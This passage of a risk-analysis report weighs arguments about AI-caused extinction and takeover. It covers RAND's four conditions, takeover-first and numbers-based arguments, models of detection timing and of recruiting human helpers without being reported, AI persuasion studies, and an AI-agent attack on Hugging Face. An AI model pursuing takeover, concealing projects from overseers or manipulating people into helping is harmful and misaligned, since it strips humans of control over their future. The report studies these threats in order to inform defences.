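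Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any realistic means of regaining influence over their future. Disempowerment can happen without a disaster, as institutions hand over more decisions and gradually lose the ability to take them back. A safeguard designed to detect sudden damage might miss this process.

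They do write one equation, for the gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

But they point out that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate G and the equation only frames a question. A widening gap need not be dangerous if the safeguards began with a large margin, and a constant gap may already be unsafe.

The map makes it easy to spot an incomplete argument, and it can help with some spending decisions even though it has no scores. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' halving rule applies to any pathway that needs all its steps, so a funder choosing between two safeguards on the same pathway can compare how much each would reduce the probability of its step, without knowing the probability of extinction. Blocking one pathway may leave others open, so the funder also needs some idea of how much each pathway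 contributes to the risk. To choose between AI safeguards and a telescope that finds asteroids, the funder has to estimate the relative size of the two risks.

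## RAND's 2025 study of AI and extinction: the capabilities each route requires

Sienicki and Sienicki describe general pathways and leave open whether any particular hazard could cause extinction. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon at RAND had examined that question a year earlier in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). They took three hazards that many people regard as existential risks and asked whether an AI system could use any of them to kill everyone.

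The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that they started out sceptical. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this.

One convincing scenario would refute a hypothesis of this kind, but failing to find one does much less to confirm it. Three people examined three known hazards, so they could not rule out a hazard that nobody has thought of. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a scenario that might well succeed would not refute it unless someone could show that it would succeed.

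The team asked only whether an attempt could succeed, and used the strictest endpoint of any assessment discussed so far. They counted a global catastrophe or the collapse of society only if too few people survived to continue the species.

### Three hazards and what stands in the way

| Route | Obstacle that decides the result | The team's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People live in too many places | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
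| Pandemic | Some communities are isolated, and others would isolate themselves | Extinction is possible, but the team could not say whether it is likely |
| Deliberate heating | It would take industry on a very large scale, under international monitoring | A true extinction threat, but with an unclear role for AI |

On nuclear war, the team broadly agree with Ord and with the 2025 review in *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*. The obstacle to extinction is mostly geographical, and a more intelligent attacker would still face it, so progress in AI alone gives little reason to revise the conclusion. Larger arsenals or undiscovered effects, the possibilities that Ord raised, might change it.

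The obstacle to extinction by pandemic depends more on how people behave. Some communities are already remote, and Vermeer expects others to isolate themselves once they understand the danger. An AI system would have to act further against these survivors while the people who kept it running were also dying. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a trade-press article that quotes the report at length, states that the team could not determine whether extinction was likely and could not rule it out. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely on the same question.

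Ordinary climate change does not meet the team's endpoint, even if AI speeds it up, because some people could move to places that remained habitable, as far as the poles if necessary. Deliberate heating with much more potent greenhouse gases could, in principle, make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the team called this a potential falsification of their hypothesis but could not say how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

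In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' model, the obstacles to extinction by nuclear war and by pandemic belong to the last stage, resilience, where a global catastrophe fails to reach everyone. The obstacle to extinction by deliberate heating belongs to the first stage, prevention. Governments can prevent the heating by keeping control of the industry it requires, but if they fail, resilience would help little. Prevention therefore matters more for deliberate heating, as it does for mirror bacteria, than for nuclear war or pandemics.

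The team did not rank the three routes, though some press coverage did. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* says that nuclear war and climate change are unlikely routes to extinction and that pandemics are a bigger threat. That summary is fair for ordinary climate change, but it omits deliberate heating, the only hazard the team called a true extinction threat. Ranking the routes by what the hazard could do would probably put deliberate heating first, while ranking them by how much AI would add might well put pandemics first.

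Considering each hazard separately may also make extinction look harder than it is. The team acknowledge that a much smaller population, living in a collapsed society, would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. This would raise x, the chance per century that survivors die out, in the earlier calculation of whether they would rebuild first. If x rose from about 1 in 8,700 to 1 in 100 and the chance of rebuilding stayed at 1 per cent per century, the chance of recovery would fall from about 99 per cent to 50 per cent. A hazard that leaves a viable population could therefore still lead to extinction, though the team treat survival as the likely outcome of nuclear war.

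### Four conditions that act as gates

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI system would need to meet four conditions to cause extinction by any of these routes. The conditions are strict largely because the outcome is extinction. This report adds the last column of the table to assess whether an AI system would need to meet the same condition to cause a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity.

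| Condition | Why extinction requires it | Is it also necessary for the death of a tenth of humanity? |
|---|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | The obstacles are too great for anyone to overcome by accident | No: a nuclear war could begin with a false alarm |
| Control of key physical systems | Software can do physical harm only through equipment or people | No: people may control the systems and misuse them |
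| The ability to persuade people and avoid detection | The attempt needs human help, and time before anyone stops it | No: governments can wage war openly |
| The ability to operate without human maintainers | The last steps come after society has begun to collapse | No: a tenth of humanity could die while society still functioned |

The four conditions can offer some reassurance about extinction, but much less about hundreds of millions of deaths, because AI might contribute to a war or an epidemic without meeting any of the conditions in full.

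Because the conditions are gates, an AI system that was extremely good at persuasion but stopped working when the power stations closed would still fail. How unlikely this makes success depends on whether the conditions tend to occur together. Imagine that each has a 30 per cent chance of being met by some future date. If they are independent, the chance that all four are met is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8 per cent.

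If a single advance in AI would satisfy all four at once, the chance is 30 per cent, about 37 times higher. The true figure is probably between the two, because general progress in AI makes systems better at several of these things together. Counting the conditions can therefore make the risk look lower than it is. It is safer to treat the chance of meeting the hardest condition as the upper limit for meeting them all. If that condition has a 2 per cent chance, the chance of meeting the whole set is at most 2 per cent.

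At present the hardest condition to meet is probably operating without people. The Sociable quotes the team's judgement that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. An AI system would need human help at first but would have to manage without it by the end. The next section considers how much these obstacles have shrunk with better robots and more persuasive systems, and the objection that an AI system might take control first and face most of them later, if at all.

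The condition about objectives is the easiest to dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI can pose a catastrophic risk without hostility or any explicit intention to harm people. They also count collapse and permanent disempowerment as catastrophes, not only extinction, so their argument does not directly contradict Vermeer, who claims only that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

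He is probably right about pandemics, because someone would have to pursue the isolated survivors. But an AI system with some other goal, indifferent to whether people lived, might persist with something that made the planet uninhabitable and resist attempts to stop it, without aiming for extinction. A more careful condition would require an objective that the system pursues even if doing so causes extinction. The objective could also come from a person who directs the system, in which case a well-behaved AI would be a safeguard only if it refused to help.

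Vermeer thinks that someone could plausibly build an AI system that meets all four conditions, perhaps without intending to. Developers are already trying to make systems more autonomous, and he notes that they have observed a capacity for scheming and deception in AI systems.

### Capability is more than knowledge

The condition about physical systems belongs under the first of the six criteria, required capability and resources. Analysts often give this criterion a single mark, such as "high" or "falling", but it combines at least five requirements:

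| Requirement | What it means | How AI might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understanding what to do and why it might fail | Most directly, by answering questions and explaining mistakes |
| Skilled handling | Doing the physical work reliably | Partly, since advice helps but does not replace practice |
| Materials | Obtaining what the work needs, often through suppliers who can refuse | Little directly |
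| Infrastructure | Buildings, equipment, energy and staff | Little until automation is far more widespread |
| Time | Carrying on long enough without failing or being stopped | Somewhat, by shortening the stages that depend on information |

Surgery is a useful comparison. A person can know every step of an operation and still be unable to perform it, and even an excellent surgeon can do little without an operating theatre, supplies and other staff. If a language model passes medical examinations, that is evidence of medical knowledge but very little evidence of practical skill or access to those resources.

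When one requirement becomes easier, the others limit the gain. If a lawful engineering project takes two months of learning what to do and ten months of practice, purchasing and construction, using AI to cut the learning to one week shortens the whole project by only about 15 per cent. If a supplier refuses to sell a necessary material, the project doesn't finish.

AI's effect on the number of capable people depends on whether knowledge and skill usually come together. Suppose that in a city of a million, 1,000 people have the knowledge for a difficult task and 1,000, chosen independently, have the practical skill. On average, one person will have both. An AI system that gave everyone the knowledge would raise that number to 1,000. But people usually acquire knowledge and skill in the same training. If 900 people already had both, the AI system would add only 100. A prediction that AI will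 greatly increase the number of dangerous actors therefore depends on either many people having the skill but lacking the knowledge, or AI being able to supply the skill as well.

Hazards also differ in who already meets the requirements. Several governments have nuclear weapons, so a nuclear war could happen without AI making anyone more capable. Deliberate heating, as the RAND team describes it, would take industrial capacity that few organisations could command and that better advice would not supply. Most of the concern about AI providing knowledge is about biology, because governments and developers worry that a novice with a good enough assistant might do work that previously took years of training.

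### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that worry. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together modelled a complex biological procedure. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

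The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the group with language models would have reversed the order.

The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a rise from the internet group's 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent.

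They had planned for far higher success rates, of about 19 per cent without language models and 40 per cent with them. In a separate survey, specialists and superforecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. These forecasts overestimated how well people using AI would do in a laboratory, whereas forecasters in the 2022 tournament had underestimated AI's progress on a written mathematics test.

Some secondary results favoured the language models. Participants who had them did better on four of the five tasks, though no single difference was statistically significant among everyone who enrolled. On one core task, 69 per cent succeeded with language models and 55 per cent without, and the difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. Participants with language models also tended to get further through tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks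 and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome, but it uses more of the data. The results as a whole most plausibly show a modest benefit.

The trial measured only part of what a real project would require. The organisers provided the laboratory, so participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up the infrastructure. The organisers also simplified some of the tasks and had participants work on them separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish. These conditions made the trial easier than a real project, but it may also have been harder in one way, because participants had only a four-hour introduction to language models and could work on the tasks only during the sessions. With more time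 and practice, they might have used the models better.

Even so, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, according to one of the trial's organisers, whose reflections were published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The result was surprising partly because OpenAI's o3, which was available to participants, had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The organiser also values the trial for establishing how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. If a later trial found that AI raised success by 15 percentage points, readers could compare that increase with this baseline.

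A rise of 15 points would take the success rate from 6.6 to about 22 per cent. The upper end of the trial's confidence interval corresponds to roughly 17 per cent, if the internet group's rate is taken at face value. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that models from mid-2025 don't help novices that much. It provides no direct evidence about teams of experts, who might ask better questions and notice wrong answers. METR's author thinks studies of experts are essential but will be much harder to run.

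### What has changed since mid-2025

Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running, by METR's count, and have released many more since. The organiser proposes running a new trial about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, comparable to some leading written tests, and finding people able to run it was harder than covering the cost.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the language models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. This evidently also contributed to the trial's result, which many people had explained by novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is difficult to put into words. The trial is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that a lack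 of practical skill would hold novices back even if they had a reliable assistant.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. That makes the trial less reassuring, but better advice doesn't necessarily mean success in the laboratory. In a simple model where success requires both correct advice and competent handling, raising the chance of correct advice from 50 to 90 per cent while handling stays the same would multiply the success rate by 1.8, for example from 5 to 9 per cent. The effect could be larger if good advice also improves people's handling, or smaller if something else stops them first.

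Evidence from professional science is consistent with AI helping more with information than with physical work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders. Of these, 54 per cent saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, 13 per cent in automating workflows and experiments, and 1 per cent in hands-on laboratory work.

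These are opinions about commercial value, and most of the scientists concerned already have the skills that novices lack, so the survey can't show how much AI would help an untrained person. It does suggest that the physical part of the work was still changing slowly in 2026. That could change, since R&D World also reports that investors are funding companies that aim to automate scientific work from end to end. Such automation would affect skilled handling and infrastructure, two requirements that a language model alone mostly doesn't remove.

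### Warning signs and advice

Extinction by any of the team's routes would require all four conditions, so each one can serve as a warning sign. Evaluators can look for AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not give them or that deceive their supervisors. Governments can track how much control over critical physical systems people have handed to AI. They can also watch for AI systems that no longer depend on people for power, repairs or replacement parts, which would be a large and visible change in the economy.

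The indicators are most useful if the conditions are met one after another. If three had been met and the fourth was still far off, there would be time to act. A sudden advance that met several at once would leave much less time. A high reading on one indicator is also a poor measure of the total risk while another condition is far from being met, so an official who adds the four readings together, as in a weighted score, could raise the alarm too early or too late.

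Moon has since worked on more formal indicators. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, derives three indicators from mathematical models that ecologists use to study populations and ecosystems. Such models may suit the question of whether AI systems could sustain themselves, a question that tests of knowledge or reasoning do not address.

In Scientific American, Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving disease surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The first three measures would help whether the danger came from an AI system or from people, who, he points out, do not need AI's help to destroy themselves. Better surveillance would give communities more time to isolate themselves, and isolation is the obstacle that decides the result for pandemics. Limits on potent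 greenhouse gases would make deliberate heating harder. Fewer nuclear weapons could prevent an enormous number of deaths, but would do little to prevent direct extinction if the team's conclusion is right.

RAND has also run exercises in which participants respond to an imagined AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, reports that participants in one exercise prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan made before the crisis. After an exercise about a biological threat, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, proposed stronger biological surveillance and early warning, among other measures. Participants' priorities show where people who had to make decisions under pressure felt unprepared, but they are not evidence that a measure works.

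Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution. He argues that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI, and that they should not give up these benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. This argument goes further than his team's findings support. Someone who valued the benefits greatly might still accept a delay if the chance of extinction were high enough, and the team did not estimate that chance. His case for safety research is stronger because it doesn't depend on the size of the extinction risk. The research should also reduce smaller, more certain harms from AI.

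## The argument that AI takeover would come first: speed, concealment and human help

RAND's four conditions describe an AI system that tries to kill everyone while people still run the world. In a June 2025 reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, argued instead that an AI system, or a group of people working with one, would take control first, which would require far fewer deaths. Whoever held control could then cause extinction, if they wanted to, by any means and over any length of time.

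The Observatory also objected that Vermeer's team never explained why an advanced system would limit itself to three hazards people already know about. But it approved of the team's decision to study what AI could do instead of what it would want. In its view, a system capable of taking control is dangerous whether the harmful goal comes from the system or its owner.

RAND's team asked about direct extinction, so a different path to the same end doesn't refute its findings on nuclear war or pandemics. But a ranking of hazards by how directly they could kill everyone leaves out the route that worries Ord most, in which people lose control and the deaths, if any, come later.

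### The example of Rotterdam

In May 1940 German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered because further resistance seemed pointless. The Observatory uses this to estimate how many deaths a takeover needs:

1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013 per cent.

The same share of today's population would be about a million people. Extinction would take nearly 8,000 times as many deaths.

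The Dutch surrendered because Germany could credibly threaten to destroy more cities, not because of the share of people killed. German troops had invaded four days before the bombing of Rotterdam and were already deep inside the country. German bombing later killed more than 40,000 of Britain's 48 million people, over six times the share of the Dutch population killed in Rotterdam, but no German army had landed in Britain and it did not surrender. An AI system would likewise need a believable threat of further force, and the low death toll in Rotterdam doesn't show that it could acquire one.

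The Dutch armed forces also had a commander who could surrender on their behalf, whereas the world has nearly 200 governments and no common commander. Even after the 1940 surrender, the Dutch government carried on from London, and Allied armies ended the occupation five years later. A worldwide takeover would leave no allies to come to the rescue, as the Observatory could point out, but it would also be much harder because it would have to include every power strong enough to reverse it. So although the example is good evidence that control can be gained with few deaths, it is poor evidence that the control would last.

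How long control lasts is crucial to the claim about unlimited time. Let k be the chance per year that a controller who wants extinction achieves it, and l the chance per year that the controller loses power. If both are small and constant, the chance that extinction comes first is approximately

k / (k + l).

With k at 0.1 per cent and l at 1 per cent, this is about 9 per cent. If l falls to 0.001 per cent, it rises to about 99 per cent, even though the controller is no better at killing people. The Observatory in effect sets l at zero. Human rulers have lost power through death, disputed succession and foreign invasion. An AI system that ruled the whole world would not grow old or have foreign enemies, but its hardware could fail, and its copies could come to disagree. Setting l at zero is therefore an assumption, though a very small l is not absurd.

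### Greater numbers or greater intelligence

The Observatory does not explain in detail how an AI system would get into such a position. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, offered an explanation in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He argues that AI systems could overpower humanity even if none was more capable than a skilled person, because there could be so many of them. By "defeat" he means that people could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained, which need not mean extinction. He assumes for the sake of argument that the systems cooperate against humanity, and leaves their reasons to other essays.

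His calculation starts with a developer that trains the first human-level system in about 2036, using 10³⁰ computing operations. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing effort that went into training would then be enough to run a single copy for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years,

or to run 300 million copies for one year. That is about 6 per cent of the world's 5 billion people of working age. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money for more hardware and to find ways of running on less, so that their number could soon reach billions.

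If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be only 30 million of them, though Karnofsky says that the central assumptions of the forecast he draws on would give a higher figure than his own. It is less clear what so many copies would do as remote workers in their first year. Companies could not reorganise fast enough to employ them all, and much of the economy depends on physical work. The copies would therefore accumulate wealth more slowly, but Karnofsky's conclusion might still hold with far fewer of them.

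Karnofsky compares the AI systems to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Unlike these humans, the AI systems depend on computers on Earth, which people can switch off. He accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but expects a large population to find protection from shutdown. He also isn't reassured that many companies and governments would have their own AI. A balance of power protects people only if rival owners' systems oppose one another, and his scenario assumes that they cooperate.

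Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, base their case on superior intelligence instead. The main claim of their book, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the online supplement to the chapter "We'd Lose", calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with such a system "a dicey affair".

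Yudkowsky's earlier essay *AGI Ruin* gives part of the reasoning. He sees no reason why AI should be limited to human ability or learning speed, and he expects it to need less evidence than people do to reach a conclusion. The amount it can learn from a given piece of evidence is limited, but he considers that limit very high. The answer to a yes-or-no question can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by their probability. It therefore takes at least 20 answers to find the right explanation among a million equally likely ones, since 2²⁰ is about a million.

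This limit concerns the amount of evidence, not the time it takes to collect. If every answer required a month-long physical test, and each test depended on the previous result, 20 answers would take 20 months however intelligent the system was. Yudkowsky's case for speed is therefore strongest for work a system can do by reasoning or simulation, and weaker for anything it must build and test.

| Argument | Criteria it depends on most | What would weaken it most |
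|---|---|---|
| RAND: direct extinction is very hard | Required capability, human cooperation | Machines that can run industry without people |
| The Observatory: control comes first | Reversibility, human cooperation | Evidence that people could regain control |
| Karnofsky: AI systems could outnumber people | Scalability, detectability | AI systems that do not cooperate with one another |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: AI systems could outthink people | Required capability, speed | Slow progress from human level to far beyond it |

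### How much time people would have

The RAND team's reasoning implies that people would have time to respond, because extinction takes so many steps. Vermeer notes in Scientific American that some of these steps would come after society had started to collapse. People could notice what was happening at any step, and survivors could isolate themselves before the last one.

The Observatory thinks the chance to respond ends at the takeover, before most of those steps. Yudkowsky doubts that people would get much warning even of the takeover. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that events do not naturally happen on "a timescale that makes it easy for us to react". RAND and its critics could both be right, since people might have years before the last survivors were in danger but only weeks to prevent a loss of control.

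Speed affects the chance of detection as well as the time available afterwards. Imagine a hidden project that people have a 2 per cent chance of noticing in any given week, and a response that takes eight weeks to organise. If the project lasts a year, people must notice it within the first 44 weeks. Their chance of stopping it is

1 − 0.98⁴⁴ ≈ 59 per cent.

If the project lasts only ten weeks, they must notice it within the first two, and the chance that they do falls to about 4 per cent, even though it is as easy to notice in any one week as before.

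| | Chance of stopping a project that lasts a year | Chance of stopping one that lasts ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% weekly chance of noticing, eight-week response | 59% | 4% |
| Weekly chance of noticing doubled | 83% | 8% |
| Response time halved | 62% | 11% |

In this example, better monitoring helps more against the slow project and a quicker response helps more against the fast one. In practice, the weekly chance of detection would usually rise rather than stay constant, because projects become easier to notice as they grow.

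The pace of AI progress before any attack matters too. In the discussion of *The Problem*, an essay from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, a reader pointed out that systems about as good as humans at broad skills might exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones. People would then face the stronger systems with years of experience and with the weaker systems' help. Someone who was apparently a co-author replied that they agreed on most major points and that the essay needed a rewrite. The weaker systems would be much less useful if they sided with the stronger ones, as in Karnofsky's scenario.

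Defenders may also gain from fast progress. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario of very rapid AI development, argues that widespread early detection would make it hard for a biological attack to reach the whole world unnoticed, and that a world with the scenario's advanced technology could also deploy countermeasures widely. This is a good objection to any story in which only the attacker's technology improves, but it depends on people installing the defences in time, which better technology alone does not ensure.

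### Hidden, visible and accumulating dangers

People can fail to respond even when they have plenty of time and nothing is hidden.

| | Sudden hidden attack | Slow process visible to everyone | Accumulating harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people see beforehand | Very little | The process, but not where it leads | Each harm, but not the combined effect |
| Why they may not act | They have too little time | Stopping is costly and needs agreement | Each harm seems tolerable |
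| When the response window closes | Perhaps before any visible damage | When people can no longer manage without AI | When society can no longer absorb the next shock |

In one real case of a hidden attack, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days later.

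One case is very weak evidence about typical delays. If delays are exponentially distributed, a single nine-day delay between the start of the attack and its tracing is compatible with an average of anything from two and a half days to almost a year (at 95 per cent confidence). Attacks that nobody notices never enter the record, so known cases probably make detection look faster than it is. The disclosure date also isn't necessarily when the victim first noticed the attack. Still, the dates illustrate that people can know about an attack for days before they know who or what is behind it.

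A slow takeover might need no concealment. Karnofsky expects people to deploy AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, possibly giving them direct control of robots and weapons. He guesses that some warning signs would appear before a takeover, but he compares it to a revolution, in which people can quickly move from peace to fighting once they see a chance of success. Observers could then know the danger was growing without knowing when to act.

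Stopping also becomes harder as people lose the ability to do without AI. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that if robots take over many repair tasks, there may be too few trained people to restore services after a disaster. If the number of people who can run a country's power grid without AI falls by 10 per cent a year, and the country needs 40 per cent of the original number, it loses the ability to run the grid without AI in the ninth year (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). Anyone could follow the decline in published statistics, but no incident would mark the point at which the ability was lost.

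Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a danger that requires neither an attack nor a takeover. She calls the usual scenarios "decisive" because one abrupt event destroys humanity or its potential. In her "accumulative" alternative, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic upheaval and rights violations.

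Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance begins in one place and spreads through the links between economic, political and military institutions. Feedback then amplifies it, as when surveillance provokes resistance and governments respond with more surveillance. At some threshold, a small additional disturbance produces an abrupt change in the whole system. Any partial recoveries before then can make the decline harder to recognise.

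Such a decline could go unnoticed. If a society loses 3 per cent of its remaining capacity to absorb shocks each year, after allowing for repairs, it has about 72 per cent of the original left after 11 years and 69 per cent after 12. If surviving a shock takes 70 per cent, the society would survive it after 11 years but not after 12, although the two years would look much alike.

If repairs slightly exceeded the damage, however, the society would grow more resilient. Nobody can measure the rate of damage or repair well, and Kasirzadeh leaves estimating the threshold to other work. The claim that the collapse would be permanent is also doubtful, because there are reasons to expect survivors to rebuild. Her account is more convincing as a description of how AI could weaken society's defences against every hazard than as a separate route to extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe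 war's effect on those defences in much the same way.

*Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, from Imagining the Digital Future, quotes an expert who thinks that AI could disempower humanity and cause its extinction either quickly, through a "rogue AI" event, or gradually, and that such an outcome could be more likely than not. A government that prepared only for a sudden attack would be unprepared for a gradual takeover.

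### Human help before a takeover

An AI system without a body depends on people, or on machines people have built and connected. According to The Sociable, RAND's study found that AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to do so and it had enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. People would grant that access and power, quite possibly for ordinary commercial reasons. If so, the AI would not need to persuade them to help, and they would have nothing suspicious to report.

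Other help might require persuasion, and AI systems have become good at that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 participants discussed a political question by text with either an AI system or a person. The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, first released the results in June. Elite competitive debaters moved participants' opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and stood to win cash prizes.

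In another experiment, AI competed with professional fundraisers to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence, compared with a conversation on a neutral subject.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so their scepticism would offer little protection.

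Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations also disappeared after about four and a half months. A long campaign would therefore need repeated contact, which would give people more chances to notice it.

The participants were also paid volunteers who chatted with strangers, typically for 10 to 14 minutes. Giving away a few pence is very different from joining a project that might kill people. The study is strong evidence that AI can outdo skilled people at ordinary written persuasion, but weak evidence that it could recruit accomplices.

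Even a persuasive system would have trouble with people who refuse and then talk. Let s be the chance that a person agrees to help, and r the chance that the person reports the request instead. If the system approaches people one at a time, the average number it recruits before the first report is

s / r.

If s is 0.1 per cent and r is 1 per cent, the ratio s/r is 0.1, and tripling s raises it only to 0.3. The ratio matters far less if the helpers believe they are doing ordinary work, so concealment depends more on that belief than on how persuasively someone asks for their help.

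### Human labour after a takeover

The RAND team's condition that an AI be able to manage without people applies to a system that kills the people who maintain it. A system that took control first could keep people at work in power stations and factories while it replaced them. Takeover alone might never require replacing them. The Observatory's argument weakens RAND's reassurance most on this point, because a system already in control could take its time over a problem that it would otherwise have to solve during a collapse.

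People would still have some power over an AI ruler that depended on their work. In September 1944 Dutch railway workers went on strike against the German occupation. The Germans kept military trains running with their own staff, and a German ban on food transport helped to cause a famine. The strike hurt the occupiers, but it would have hurt them more if nobody else could have driven the trains. Capable robots would similarly let an AI ruler replace workers who refused to cooperate.

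Robots were not yet such a substitute when Vermeer and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2025. Millions of vehicles, drones and other robots were already in use, and developers had begun to train general-purpose AI models for robots, as they had for language. Vermeer and colleagues considered it plausible that someone could soon build a generally capable robot, but said many problems remained. They also cited an assessment that widespread use of humanoid robots within ten years looked increasingly feasible.

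Even with generally capable robots, an industry would still be far from able to maintain itself. Robots need electricity, spare parts and computer chips, and each of these depends on mines, factories and transport. An economy that has automated 99 per cent of its tasks can still stop if the rest are essential and nobody does them. Robots that can walk or assemble products are therefore only partial evidence that this condition can be met. A complete supply chain, from raw materials to repaired machines, that ran for years without people would be better evidence.

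### Can anyone test the argument?

Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares say their case is too loosely specified. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their critique "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", which 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists among the responses to the book. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds examples that don't make sense and premises that the book doesn't fully explain. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the case as dependent on open questions. The Observatory concedes that takeover scenarios are speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove them.

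The usual defence of predicting an AI takeover without specifying the plan is that we can predict a chess champion will beat a beginner without predicting the champion's moves. The chess prediction is reliable because the rules are fixed and the champion has a record of victories. AI systems have no record of winning control over countries, and nobody knows which advantages would decide such a contest. The comparison shows that an unspecified plan could succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed.

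Leaving the AI's plan unspecified also makes it hard to compare a takeover with other hazards. An analyst can check whether a pandemic would reach isolated communities, but can't do the same for a takeover if any failed plan could be replaced by one nobody has described. Because an AI might use an undescribed method, RAND's conclusion from three known hazards is also less secure, and neither side can settle the dispute by listing methods.

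Any AI takeover would require computers and electricity that opponents could not cut off. The AI systems would need to know whether people were obeying and be able to punish or replace those who did not. They would also have to prevent any surviving government or rival AI system from reversing the takeover. Takeover involves far fewer targets than extinction, because an attacker must subdue every organised power rather than reach every person, but those powers can fight back.

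Karnofsky's best answer is that people may meet many of these requirements themselves, because handing work to AI is profitable. The danger then depends partly on how much work people hand over, which governments can observe and limit. Vermeer and colleagues recommend that manufacturers build safety into robots from the start and favour specialised designs over general ones. They also want mandatory security standards and bans on combinations of abilities that pose excessive risks. However, they found few, if any, restrictions that would not threaten economic competitiveness.

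## OpenAI's and the European Union's criteria for choosing which risks to watch

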